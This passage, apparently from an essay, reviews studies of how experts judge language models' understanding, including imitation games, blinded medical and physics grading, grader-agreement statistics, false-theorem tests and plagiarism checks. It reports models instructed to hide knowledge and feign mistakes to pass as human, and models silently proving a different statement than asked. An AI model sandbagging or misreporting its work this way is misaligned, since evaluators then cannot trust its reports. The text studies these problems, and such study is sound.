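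Like Collins, a language model has learned about a field from its words without ever having adjusted a detector. The model has read more than any physicist, but it hasn't spent time among them as Collins did. Collins thinks that people who only read the journals miss a great deal that they could learn only by spending time with specialists, including which published papers the specialists ignore. On the other hand, the ban that protected Collins would hide one of the strengths of current models, as the proof that Strominger's group spent a week checking suggests.

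### Experts on a single philosopher

Eric Schwitzgebel and his colleagues set a harder task in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023). They trained GPT-3 further on the works of Daniel Dennett, a philosopher of mind, and then put ten philosophical questions to both Dennett and the model. They collected four answers to each question from the model, without selecting the best ones. Judges tried to pick Dennett's answer out of the five, knowing that a machine had written the other four. They could not ask any questions themselves.

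Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work correctly picked out his answers 51% of the time. Guessing would have given 20%, and the researchers had predicted 80%. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's. Readers of philosophy blogs scored 48%, and people without a background in philosophy did little better than chance.

The experts' 51% represents much more skill than the psychiatrists' similar score with PARRY, because the experts were choosing among five answers and the psychiatrists between two. Under the usual statistical model of such choices, a judge who picks correctly from five answers 51% of the time would pick correctly from two about 77% of the time. GPT-3 also had four attempts at each question, and one convincing answer was enough to mislead an expert. Schwitzgebel and his colleagues did not regard the experiment as a Turing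 test and expected that experts would have identified GPT-3 in a conversation.

The experts barely beat the blog readers, which is surprising given how much narrow expertise had mattered in Collins's second game. Perhaps the task depended more on knowing Dennett's style, which many readers of philosophy know, than on knowing his arguments in detail. Small details of wording could also be clues, such as whether an answer called a fellow philosopher "Dave" or "Jerry". Someone who chose correctly because of such a clue had learned nothing about how well the model understood philosophy.

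GPT-3 is an old model, which makes the experiment more instructive in one respect. In an exchange with Hofstadter, an earlier version of GPT-3 had produced the claim that fried eggs eat toast for breakfast. After some extra training on one man's books, a model with weaknesses like that could write paragraphs that specialists in those books often mistook for his.

### Clues that mislead judges

Most identification tests from 2025 and 2026 used lay judges. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) summarises one exception, a 2025 test among rock climbers. The model could use the slang and state the facts of climbing, but it could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. This suggests that experts might probe such topics, though the approach may not work for long, since climbers also write about fear and later models can learn from what they write.

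Segersven and Henttonen's own experiment was in Finnish. Thirty-six judges each questioned a hidden person and ChatGPT 5.2, choosing their own questions and knowing that one of the two was a machine. The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but the judges asked only about five questions on average. At the end, 17 judges correctly identified the machine, 16 were wrong and 3 were too unsure to count. Segersven and Henttonen had expected the judges to succeed, because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and because everyday Finnish differs greatly from formal Finnish.

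The judges' reasons are more informative than the score. Language had been the best clue in earlier games with human impostors, because outsiders made slips in the local way of speaking, but it was the worst clue with a language model. Judges took colloquial Finnish as the sign of a human in 23 rounds, and were right in 2 and wrong in 15. They did better when they relied on what they knew about the limits of language models. A scientist who has learned to recognise charlatans by their misuse of technical terms could make the same mistake as the judges who trusted colloquial Finnish, because a model is likely to use the terms correctly whether or not it can apply them.

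Judges may fail to tell two sources apart because the sources are alike or because the judges miss a real difference. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, tried to separate these possibilities with 3,824 lay judges. Each judge read a short story and two answers to a question about it, one by a person and one by a GPT model, without conversing with either. On a scale where 0 means guessing, the judges scored 1.36 at spotting GPT-4's answers and 0.77 at spotting GPT-5's. A simple statistical model that used only measurements of the text, such as length, typing errors and punctuation, separated GPT-4's answers from people's with 98% accuracy and GPT-5's with 93%. The newer model's answers were somewhat more like people's, but the judges also missed most of the evidence in the text.

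So the judges' low scores were partly due to the judges themselves. The statistical model's success is not a good guide for evaluators either, because it relied on typing errors and punctuation, which have no bearing on whether an answer shows a grasp of the story. In a test of understanding, identifying the machine by its punctuation is as much a mistake as failing to identify it. Evaluators can remove some of these clues by correcting the spelling and matching the lengths of the answers. Segersven and Henttonen matched lengths by telling the model roughly how long the person's answer was.

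Knowing about language models seems to help judges only to a limited extent. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) reuses conversations from an experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, in which 284 people took part in five-minute rounds. People who said they knew more about language models, or who used chatbots more, were not consistently better judges. Zhao and colleagues found that frequent users were better at spotting GPT-5's answers, but the advantage disappeared when they had to pick out the person's answer instead.

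### Readers compared with live questioners

An expert's verdict deserves special weight if the expert learns something by talking with a model that nobody could learn from the transcript. In *Judging the Judges*, Rathi, Bergen and Jones (2025) tested whether talking gives this advantage on a simpler question, whether someone is a person or a machine. In 616 games, students chatted for up to five minutes with a hidden person or program, usually GPT-4o, and judged which it was. Fifty other students from the same population then each read 50 of the transcripts and made the same judgment.

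The live questioners were right 64% of the time and the readers 60%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The readers did slightly better than the questioners when the partner was human (73% against 71%) but worse when it was a program (53% against 60%), so the experiment does not rule out a modest advantage for the person who asks the questions. An earlier study by the same group found a gap of 16 percentage points, but its readers and questioners came from different populations, which may explain much of the gap.

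The readers still depended on the questioners to think of questions and follow up on the answers, so the experiment doesn't show that a fixed list of questions would have worked as well as a conversation. It suggests that most of what a conversation reveals about who is answering is in the transcript, where other people can use it. If the same holds for judgements of understanding, there is little reason to trust the questioner's verdict over that of an equally qualified reader.

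The result may not extend to experts. The students had only five minutes and were not very accurate in either role, so they may have wasted the chance to ask searching questions. An expert with an afternoon can follow a suspicion through ten exchanges, but someone reading the transcript can't pursue a different one. The readers also agreed with the live verdict only 68% of the time, so one reader is a poor substitute for another judge's opinion. Several readers would be better, and it is far easier to get several specialists to read a transcript than to have each spend an afternoon with the model.

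### Sounding like an expert and knowing the subject

The same model can pass or fail a blind test depending on its instructions. When GPT-4o had only a brief instruction to persuade the questioner that it was human, the readers in Rathi and colleagues' experiment took it for a person 30% of the time. With instructions to write informally and make spelling mistakes, the figure was 84%, higher than for real people. The instructions changed the model's manner but not its knowledge, and a test result that can change that much without any change in understanding is a poor measure of understanding.

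The instructions can require a model to hide what it knows. For the Finnish games, ChatGPT wrote its own role description, in which it was to forget details, sometimes answer evasively, and avoid understanding things too quickly and perfectly. This was good advice for passing as an ordinary Finn, and similar advice would help a model pass as a specialist. Suppose a specialist can answer 15 of 20 hard questions correctly and a model can answer all 20. A judge who recognises correct answers will soon suspect the one who never makes a mistake, so the model will fail because it knows more than the specialist, although it could pass by deliberately getting five questions wrong.

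Collins did not face this problem, since nobody expected a sociologist to know more physics than the physicists. It did not arise with PARRY either. But it makes Feigenbaum's test less suitable for a model that may answer some questions better than its human rival and others worse. His judge would learn more by saying which answer was better, and why, before guessing who wrote it.

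## Blind grading by expert panels

In blind grading, experts score unlabelled answers for quality without being asked to guess who wrote them. A model that knows more than the human it is compared with gains marks for that knowledge, which could identify it as a model in a guessing test. The meaning of the scores depends on which qualities the researchers chose to score, what they compared the model with, and how many experts graded each answer.

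### Specialists on superconductivity

In *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models*, Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues (2025) applied this method to the physics of cuprates, a group of ceramics containing copper and oxygen that conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. After four decades, physicists still disagree about why. The evidence is spread over thousands of papers that use different techniques and often seem to conflict, so a newcomer would benefit greatly from a reliable guide.

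A panel of 12 specialists wrote 67 questions about the field and an expected answer to each. In December 2024 the team put the questions to six systems. ChatGPT, Perplexity, Claude and Gemini were general chatbots that could search the web. The other two, Google's NotebookLM and a system the team had built itself, answered from a collection of 1,726 experimental papers.

Nine experts then divided up the questions and graded the answers without knowing which system had written which answer. They scored each answer 0 for bad, 1 for acceptable or 2 for good on four qualities: balance between competing views, completeness, brevity, and support from experiments. The team kept a score only if the same expert had graded all the systems on that question and quality, so that a severe grader could not lower one system's scores more than another's.

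NotebookLM did best on completeness, support and balance, and slightly better than most on brevity. The team's own system clearly outperformed all four chatbots only on support. Statistical tests found no significant difference in completeness between it and any of the chatbots.

The specialists' comments are better evidence about understanding than the scores are. The specialists found the systems surprisingly competent, and all six systems gave satisfactory answers when asked at what chemical composition one cuprate goes through a particular electronic transition. The systems did worse when a question required them to connect ideas. For one question, the panel expected ten kinds of evidence that a quantum critical point, a change of phase at absolute zero, explains how cuprates behave, but even the best answers covered only a few. The collection included papers with some of the missing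 evidence, but those papers did not mention quantum critical points. A specialist would know that the measurements were relevant anyway.

That looks like a failure of understanding, in the sense of using a field's ideas in new cases. But the systems that worked from the collection first had to search it for relevant passages, and a model cannot connect papers that the search did not return. The experiment does not show how much of the failure came from the search rather than the model.

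Other errors would have been hard for an outsider to spot. One answer presented an early view about some cuprates without saying that later papers, also in the collection, had overturned it. The same answer cited neutron scattering as evidence about a property that the technique does not measure. The specialists noted that the systems usually sounded authoritative and sometimes presented speculation as consensus. The scoring scheme had no separate mark for false statements, so an answer could score well for balance, completeness, brevity and referencing and still contain a false statement.

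The comparison between systems also has weaknesses. The team had told NotebookLM to summarise the major points of view, prefer experimental sources and write for a reader with a doctorate in physics. The graders scored balance and experimental support, so some of NotebookLM's lead may have come from those instructions. Its answers set out numbered "perspectives", so the graders may have recognised them without a name. Nobody graded answers by human specialists on the same scale, so the scores rank the systems but don't measure how far each one fell short of a physicist. Guo and colleagues did not report how closely the graders agreed.

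The panel graded only the first answer from each system. Several specialists thought answers to follow-up questions were better, but nobody tested this impression. There are at least two possible explanations for it. A second question may prompt a system to use knowledge it left out the first time, or the specialist may have named the missing measurement in the follow-up, so that the better answer shows what the specialist knew. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by using follow-ups that contain no physics, such as "What other evidence is there?", and having the panel grade first and last answers in a random order without labels.

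The systems were already old when the study appeared, and some panel members had noticed that newer ones handled text better. In *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) later had models classify thousands of papers on superconductivity. Their work did not include blind grading by specialists, so it does not update the panel's verdict.

### Whole consultations, graded by specialists

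Medical researchers have had specialists grade entire conversations. The best-known studies concern AMIE, a system that Google developed to interview patients and suggest diagnoses. In these studies, the model asks most of the questions, a patient answers, and a specialist who took no part in the conversation grades it.

In the first large study, *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), trained actors played patients in 159 written scenarios. Each actor went through a scenario twice by text chat, once with AMIE and once with one of 20 primary care physicians, in random order and for up to 20 minutes each. The actors did not know which was which, and both AMIE and the physicians were told not to reveal it. Three specialists in the relevant branch of medicine then graded both consultations blind. They preferred AMIE on 30 of 32 measures,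 including diagnosis, treatment plans and empathy. There was no clear difference on the other two, which were whether it was right to refer the patient onward and whether the consultation was free of invented information.

AMIE's replies were much longer than the physicians' and better structured. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made AMIE seem more empathetic. It may also have let the graders work out which transcript came from the machine. The physicians were not used to consulting by live text chat. These problems matter less for diagnosis, because the specialists compared each list of possible diagnoses with an answer that the scenario's writers had fixed in advance. AMIE listed more possibilities than the physicians, but its first choice was also right more often, and a longer list doesn't help with that.

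Using actors and fixed scenarios has several advantages over an expert's free conversation with a model. AMIE and the physician face the same case, so neither can do better by getting an easier patient. The graders know the correct diagnosis and which questions a good doctor would have asked, so they can notice omissions as well as errors. Because the actors follow a script, they are less likely to steer the model towards the answer, although many were medical students or clinicians who could have given hints without meaning to.

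Because each case had two consultations, one with AMIE and one with a physician, Tu and colleagues could also investigate why AMIE did better. They gave AMIE the transcripts of the physicians' consultations and asked it for diagnoses. According to an automated grader, these were about as accurate as the diagnoses AMIE made from its own consultations, and more accurate than the physicians' own. The physicians had apparently asked good enough questions but drawn poorer conclusions from the answers. An expert who has had one conversation with one model can't separate its skill at asking questions from its skill at interpreting the answers.

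Making cases easier to grade reliably can make them less realistic. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, Liévin, Palepu and colleagues (2026) tested a later version of AMIE on 100 scenarios, each with three visits. They point out that their cases had definite answers so that graders could score them reliably. Real treatment decisions often have several defensible answers. On the first visit, the specialists judged 95% of AMIE's plans appropriate overall, compared with 72% of the physicians'. But 6 of the 15 measures of plan quality concerned the use of clinical guidelines. Google had designed this version of AMIE to search and cite guidelines, while the physicians, who worked in Canada and India, had to use British ones. As with NotebookLM, the graders were partly scoring the system on what its designers had built it to do.

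Blinding is also harder when conversations are spoken instead of typed. In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026), AMIE watched and listened to actors on video calls. AMIE had no face on screen, and the physicians turned their cameras off so that appearance would not influence anyone. Graders rated AMIE at least as good as the physicians on the main clinical skills, while the actors preferred the physicians for rapport. A voice may still reveal whether the speaker is AMIE or a physician, which makes any preference between them harder to interpret.

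Results were more even with real patients. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, had 100 patients of a Boston clinic chat with AMIE in the days before an urgent appointment. Three clinicians later graded AMIE's and the physicians' diagnoses and treatment plans blind. They found no clear difference in overall quality, but rated the physicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. Scripted cases may leave out much of what makes a plan practical. The physicians also had the advantage of seeing the patient, and they had received AMIE's suggestions beforehand, which weakens the comparison.

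That also weakens the study's check against later diagnoses. Eight weeks after the appointments, AMIE's list contained the final diagnosis in the patient's chart in 90% of cases. But AMIE may have influenced what some physicians wrote in those charts.

### How far graders agree

A panel's average can look precise even if its members disagree badly. Counting how often graders give the same score can be a very misleading measure of agreement, because some matches happen by chance. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) describes experts who answered multiple-choice questions about research papers, with three experts on each paper. At least two of the three agreed 92% of the time. However, if a question has two options, at least two experts must agree, and if it has three equally popular options, at least two will agree 78% of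 the time by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was only .34 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

Cohen's kappa makes the same kind of correction for two graders:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two experts each pass 90 of 100 answers and agree on 90 of the 100. If they had passed answers at random at that rate, they would have agreed on 82 (81 passes and 1 failure), so kappa is (.90 − .82) ÷ (1 − .82), or .44. If each had passed only 50 answers and still agreed on 90, chance agreement would have been 50 and kappa .80. Agreement is less impressive when nearly every answer gets the same mark, because chance alone would produce much of it. For scales with several points, researchers use weighted kappa, which counts close ratings as partial agreement.

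In *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026), two security experts graded 192 short explanations that language models had written about web requests, most of which were attacks. The experts scored each explanation from 0 to 5 on several qualities, without talking with the models.

| What the experts scored | Same score | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
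|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy about the request's target and mechanism | 98.4% | 99.5% | .80 |
| Completeness of the reasoning | 52.1% | 99.5% | .24 |

The experts were almost always within one point of each other on completeness, but this is weak evidence of agreement. The average total score was 4.8 out of 5, so most marks must have been near the top, and two people choosing at random between 4 and 5 would never differ by more than a point. The kappa of .80 for accuracy also needs some caution, because it depends on a small number of weak explanations. The experts differed on only three of the 192 explanations, which would have given a kappa close to 1 if their marks had been well spread, but they gave nearly every explanation the same mark.

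Still, it makes sense that graders agree more easily on accuracy than on completeness. Whether a request tries to read a password file is a matter of fact, but graders can reasonably differ about how much of the attack an explanation needs to cover. Judging whether a model understands a field seems much more like judging completeness.

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, found a similar pattern in 200 text conversations in which one person tried to support another with a personal problem. Three experts agreed fairly well on visible behaviour, such as whether the supporter had given advice (kappa of about .7 to .8, depending on the question). They agreed much less on whether a reply communicated an understanding of the other person's experience (.29). The study was about understanding feelings, and people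 wrote the supportive replies, so it is only indirect evidence about grading a model's grasp of chemistry. It also used a different weighting from Sun and colleagues, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

### What one grader's score is worth

Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, give unusually clear evidence of how far one expert's opinion of a whole conversation can be trusted. Fifteen counselling experts read transcripts of 18 sessions in Japanese, in which one language model played the counsellor and another the client for ten exchanges. The experts knew the three versions of the counsellor only as Moon, Star and Sun. Each label referred to the same version throughout, so an expert who graded several sets could have carried an opinion of Moon from one set to the next.

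The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the sessions:

intraclass correlation = variation between sessions ÷ (variation between sessions + variation between graders + everything else)

The result would be 1 if every expert gave a particular session the same score and different sessions got different scores. Differences in how severe graders are, and in how they react to the same session, both lower it. For a single expert, the result was .20 to .26 on four of the five scales, including overall quality. Only about a quarter of the variation in individual scores on those scales therefore came from differences between sessions, and the rest came from who was grading or from chance.

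The intraclass correlation was .03 on the fifth scale, which measured how well the counsellor dealt with a client's arguments against changing. The simulated clients hardly ever resisted, so the experts had almost nothing to judge. The intraclass correlation depends on the material as well as the graders, and the same experts would probably have agreed better on a mixture of excellent and dreadful sessions. They had also received no joint training, whereas formal training in the full scoring system these scales came from takes about 40 hours.

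Averaging several graders improves reliability, and the Spearman-Brown formula predicts by how much. If one grader's reliability is r, the reliability of the average of k graders is:

reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r at .25, the reliability of the average score is .75 ÷ 1.5, or .50, for three graders and 3 ÷ 3.75, or .80, for twelve. A single score can be treated as the sum of a part that all graders share, with a variance of 1, and a personal part, with a variance of 3. The shared part is then a quarter of the total variance. When three graders' scores are averaged, their personal deviations partly cancel and the variance of the personal part falls from 3 to 1, so the shared part makes up half of the total. With twelve graders, the personal variance falls to 0.25 and the shared part makes up four fifths.

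Each additional grader raises reliability less than the one before. Reaching .90 would take 27 graders, and on the scale where one expert's reliability was .03, reaching .80 would take about 130. Kiuchi and colleagues report reliabilities of .79 to .84 for averaged scores on the other four scales, which is what the formula gives for all 15 experts. But only eight to ten experts graded each session, and for nine graders the formula gives .69 to .76. Kiuchi and colleagues warn against reading their averaged figures as the reliability of the scores they observed.

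When one expert interviews a model alone, the verdict is only as reliable as a single grader's. If that reliability is .25, a second expert who grades the same transcript will often reach a noticeably different verdict. Two experts who hold separate conversations will probably agree even less, because they also ask different questions and get different answers.

Low reliability matters less when researchers compare averages over many conversations. Kiuchi's experts disagreed about individual sessions, but as a group they clearly preferred the counsellors with detailed instructions to the one with minimal instructions (about 3.2 against 2.4 for overall quality, on a scale from 1 to 5). Similarly, three graders per case may be enough to compare AMIE with physicians over 159 cases, even if they would be too few to judge a single consultation reliably.

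Agreeing on standards first can also make each grader more reliable. When Sun and colleagues had three annotators score reference explanations independently, weighted kappa was between .22 and .41. It rose to between .53 and .65 after the annotators received concrete descriptions of what each score meant, and to between .93 and .97 after they discussed their disagreements. Sun and colleagues rightly do not count the last figure as evidence of independent agreement, since annotators who have just settled their differences will agree even if they settled on the wrong answer.

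### Why a larger panel can still be wrong

Averaging works because some graders score too high where others score too low, so their errors offset each other. It doesn't correct an error that all the graders make in the same direction. If every expert adds half a point for polished prose, the average of a hundred experts is still half a point too high. If all the answers are equally polished, this bias doesn't affect their ranking, but the panel will overrate them all. If some answers are more polished than others, the panel will also favor those when it ranks them.

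Agreement statistics cannot reveal this, because they count anything the graders share as signal. Suppose one grader's reliability is .25, as before, but only half of the shared part reflects the quality of the answers. The other half reflects their polish, which in this example is unrelated to quality. The table shows how closely the panel's average would follow quality, where 1 is a perfect match.

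| Graders | Reliability of the average | Correlation with quality if graders share no bias | Correlation with quality if half of what they share is polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .25 | .50 | .35 |
| 3 | .50 | .71 | .50 |
| 12 | .80 | .89 | .63 |
| 27 | .90 | .95 | .67 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 1.00 | .71 |

The panel's reliability is the same with or without the bias, so it can't show which of the last two columns applies. Expanding the panel from 12 graders to 27 would barely help, while removing the bias would help a great deal. Even an unlimited panel with the bias does worse than a panel of 12 without it.

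Kiuchi and colleagues also had four language models grade the counselling sessions. Each model scored every session three times, and on some scales its scores hardly changed between runs. Yet all four rated overall quality 1.17 to 1.93 points higher than the experts did, on a scale from 1 to 5. Averaging the four models' scores would still leave them 1.5 points above the experts' scores. The comments suggest that the models scored higher because they often gave credit for a respectful tone and orderly progress towards a plan, while the experts complained of shallow responses to the client's emotions.

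The experts' average is not a perfect standard either, because a human panel could also share a bias. Blinding removes the influence of graders' opinions about machines, but not any shared preference for fluent writing or outdated belief held across the field. Adding more graders of the same kind cannot reveal such errors. Detecting them requires evidence from outside the panel, such as a diagnosis fixed in advance or, when experts have graded research ideas blind, the results of carrying out those ideas.

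## Tests designed to expose missing understanding

A larger panel of judges does not help if they all like the same polished wrong answer. Some researchers have instead tried to make wrong answers easier to catch by putting traps in the questions, telling the judges to expect cheating, or having an opponent contest the model's answers.

### Defining a concept and then using it

Teachers usually conclude that a student who can define a haiku knows what one is. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this inference works for people. People misunderstand a concept in only a few of the countless possible ways, and they do so consistently. Someone who believes a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and write haikus that are wrong in the same way. A handful of questions can therefore rule out every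 misunderstanding a person is likely to have.

Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions a keystone. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function that labels every possible example valid or invalid. A keystone is a minimal set of examples such that any human interpretation that labels all of them correctly also labels every other example correctly. This guarantee covers only interpretations that humans might hold. A model that misunderstands concepts in ways no human does could get the whole keystone right and still be wrong about other examples. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of legend.

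"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. But when they had to produce or edit an example of a concept they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme clearly, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then correctly judged that they did not. The reported failure rate for recognising examples was higher, at 55%, but it was scaled so that guessing would give a rate of 100%. The models actually labelled a little over a quarter of the examples wrongly.

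Nobody conversed with the models in this experiment, but the result matters for conversations because experts often start by asking for an explanation. A professor who has examined students for twenty years has a good sense of how strongly a student's clear explanation indicates understanding. The professor has no such experience with models and will probably judge their explanations by the same standard.

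The experiment lacks a proper human baseline. Mancoridis and colleagues assume that people who can define a concept can use it, and support this with examples of mistakes that no such person would make. This is convincing for the rhyme, but less so for deciding whether a Reddit post shows a particular psychological bias, since two people who know the definition could disagree about the post. Students also recite definitions they cannot apply, which is one reason exams include problems. Mancoridis and colleagues tried adding correct uses of the concept to the keystone, and found that this made the models' later success only slightly more likely. But they counted a model as successful only if it answered ten further questions without a mistake. Someone who gets 93% of such questions right would fail that test more than half the time.

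Another of their tests does not depend on human labels. They asked a model for an example, or a non-example, of a concept and then asked it in a separate query whether its own answer was an example. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and the newer o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, scored 0.03. But o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o (0.66 against 0.46) when the models wrote and answered new questions about a concept and then graded their own answers. All these models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones, but an expert can repeat the consistency test on any model by opening a second chat.

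### Proofs of false theorems

Hofstadter's question about fried eggs had a false premise that any adult could spot. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, used more than 600 problems from 2025 mathematics competitions to build a much subtler test. A language model, given the solutions, rewrote each problem as a plausible but false theorem. A former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad then improved the wording and discarded the versions that were meaningless or too obviously false, which left 504. One original problem was to find the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a certain hexagon. The altered version was to prove that the difference is 40, which is false.

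This design makes grading easier. A false statement has no valid proof, so a grader knows without reading it that any "proof" contains a mistake. Schwartz, by contrast, needed hours to confirm which formula in his draft was wrong. A language model did the grading in BrokenMath, and it agreed with the researchers' own labels on 95% of the 250 responses the researchers checked.

GPT-5 did best of the ten models tested, but it still gave supposed proofs of 29% of the false theorems. DeepSeek-V3.1 did worst, at 70%. On the problems that required a full proof, GPT-5 accepted 48% of the false versions when it could not solve the original problem, and 22% when it could. The 22% is more worrying for an evaluator, because an expert who asked only sound questions would see GPT-5 solve those problems and have no reason to suspect that a misleading question could produce a bogus proof.

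Telling the models to check the statement first helped, cutting DeepSeek-V3.1's rate by 34 percentage points. But the improvement came mainly from models that noticed the error and proved the true theorem without telling the user. An expert who skims such a reply might see a valid proof and not realise that it proves a different statement. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) describes a similar problem with ordinary factual errors, and concludes that models respond to them "ambiguously and ineffectively". It includes an experiment in which lay readers rated a statement's accuracy before and after reading a model's reply. The reply openly challenged the statement, hinted at a problem, affirmed the statement before hinting at a problem, or simply affirmed it.

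More capable models will probably do better on BrokenMath than GPT-5 did. OpenAI's o4-mini, released earlier in 2025 than GPT-5, accepted 47% of the false theorems, and across the ten models tested, those that solved more of the original problems tended to accept fewer false theorems (a correlation of −0.62). But DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted many false theorems despite being the third-best solver, so capability doesn't guarantee a good result. The leading models that UNESCO tested in 2026 also gave up some correct answers under pressure.

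Human contestants might do badly on this test too. Someone who reads "show that" in a competition trusts the examiner, and may spend an hour looking for a proof before suspecting that the question is wrong. A good contestant would probably leave an unfinished proof, whereas the model wrote a confident one, but measuring the difference would require testing people under the same conditions.

Tests with trick questions also need sensible ones, or a model could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. When Sejnowski used GPT-3, the instruction that made it reject nonsense also made it reject a sensible question about the height of an ant. Petrov and colleagues gave the models the original problems as well, and GPT-5 solved 58% of them.

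### Asking experts to look for copying

An evaluator can also change what the judges look for without changing the model's output. In an earlier study, specialists in language processing read a mix of research proposals by people and by a language model, and rated the model's as more novel. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, thought that such reviewers might miss copying because nobody had asked them to look for it. They recruited 13 specialists, told them to presume plagiarism, and had them search for the sources of 50 machine-written documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 36 of these as new proposals on topics the specialists had named as their own. The other 14 were examples earlier researchers had published to demonstrate their systems. The specialists knew that all the documents were machine-written, and they did not converse with the models.

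They scored each document from 1, for completely original work, to 5, for a method that matched an existing one step by step. A score of 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three earlier papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the researchers who wrote the source papers to check the scores of 4 and 5. These researchers confirmed plagiarism at those levels in 12 of the 50 documents, or 24%. The figure rises to 36% if it includes accusations left unconfirmed because Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the researchers.

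Two of the four sample proposals from the earlier study were among the confirmed cases. One of them introduced a "resonance graph" for estimating how certain a model is of its answers. The graph was the weighted adjacency matrix from a 2023 paper under a new name, and the rest of the method matched that paper too. The earlier reviewers were also specialists and had not noticed, so the difference seems to come mostly from the instructions.

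Software did not help much in detecting the copying. The plagiarism checker Turnitin did not find the source of any of the documents with confirmed copying. In a separate test with deliberately copied proposals, GPT-4o and Claude recognised about 89% of them when given the source paper, but far fewer when they had to find it themselves. The hard part is knowing that the source exists, which gives a specialist in the narrow field an advantage over a clever outsider.

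The reviewer had credited the model with understanding because the proposal seemed to use the field's ideas in a new way. Copying removes that reason, though it doesn't prove that the model failed to understand what it copied.

Experts who expect plagiarism will sometimes see it where there is none. The published counts imply that source authors checked 18 accusations and lowered six of them to a score of 3 or less. Four scores fell by at least two points. The source authors may also have been biased, since it is easy to see one's own work in someone else's. The specialists read only machine-written documents, so there was no human baseline. Because most research builds on earlier research, they might have given some human proposals a 4.

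Approval from a strict judge, including a suspicious one, is strong evidence of understanding, but rejection can be much weaker evidence. If the judge rejects half of the models that understand a field and 95% of those that do not, a rejection only cuts the odds of understanding roughly in half. A determined critic's objection is therefore a poor reason to drop a model that may be good.

### The paper that physicists ignored

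Collins's imitation games showed how much physics he had learned by talking with physicists. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large language models and scientific discourse*, argue that models miss what specialists learn this way, particularly when a scientific question is new. Their main example comes from a 2014 study in which gravitational-wave physicists explained why they had ignored a respectable-looking fringe paper. The physicists relied largely on tacit knowledge, which they had not written down and had picked up mostly from conversation in a small circle of experts. Models learn from what people write, and specialists seldom write a paper to say that another one is not worth reading. A model trained on every journal could therefore still take the fringe paper more seriously than any specialist would.

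*Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) offers some evidence of the danger. It compares ChatGPT 5.1 with a model that based its answers on ten papers from viXra, a website that hosts papers without vetting them. Experts marked the answers out of ten. When asked whether gravitational waves exist, ChatGPT scored 7 and 9, while the other model scored 1 and 0 for saying that the waves are real but are not ripples in spacetime. The second model wrote as fluently as a professional but evidently did not discount its sources as a physicist would. However, ChatGPT gave the accepted answer without help, and the experts easily told the two apart on questions this basic.

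The best reply to Collins and Thorne is that they found missing information, not missing understanding. A gifted physicist working alone on an island wouldn't know which papers her colleagues ignored either, and nobody would conclude that she didn't understand relativity. Some of the specialists' verdicts also leave traces in writing, for example when nobody cites a paper for ten years. A fringe paper often contains a mistake that a good physicist can find without hearing any gossip. The reply is weaker for a new paper in which nobody has yet found a mistake, because specialists must then rely on what they know about the people and methods behind it.

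Collins and Thorne also use altered versions of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with no prize behind it and lets the contestant switch. Switching wins two times in three. If the host offered the switch without opening a door, switching would make no difference, but someone merely reciting the famous answer would still recommend it. Collins and Thorne call this effect of a well-known answer "overshadowing".

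ChatGPT failed one altered version, Colin Fraser's "Dumb Monty Hall problem", in 2023, but models were succeeding at it a year or so later. Collins and Thorne attribute this to new human writing about the puzzle or to corrections made by hand, not to better reasoning. They then gave a new version to a panel of models and a panel of people, and the two panels' answers differed starkly. The comparison with people makes the models' failure more informative than failures on many trick questions. Collins and Thorne expect models to catch up with people on the new version soon, for the same reasons.

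That prediction makes their explanation hard to test, because they would count both failure and success as evidence for it. Researchers could test it by writing new versions of the puzzles for each generation of models and keeping them private until the models had answered. If the models kept improving on puzzles that nobody had written about, new writing about the old puzzles would be a much less plausible explanation. An expert can do the same on a small scale by changing one condition of a well-known problem in the field, as long as the change alters the answer and colleagues solve the changed problem correctly.

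### One adviser or two

An expert talking with a model has to think of every objection alone. In 2018 the computer scientist Geoffrey Irving and his colleagues proposed a method called debate for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Irving and his colleagues hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, which would give the honest side an advantage.

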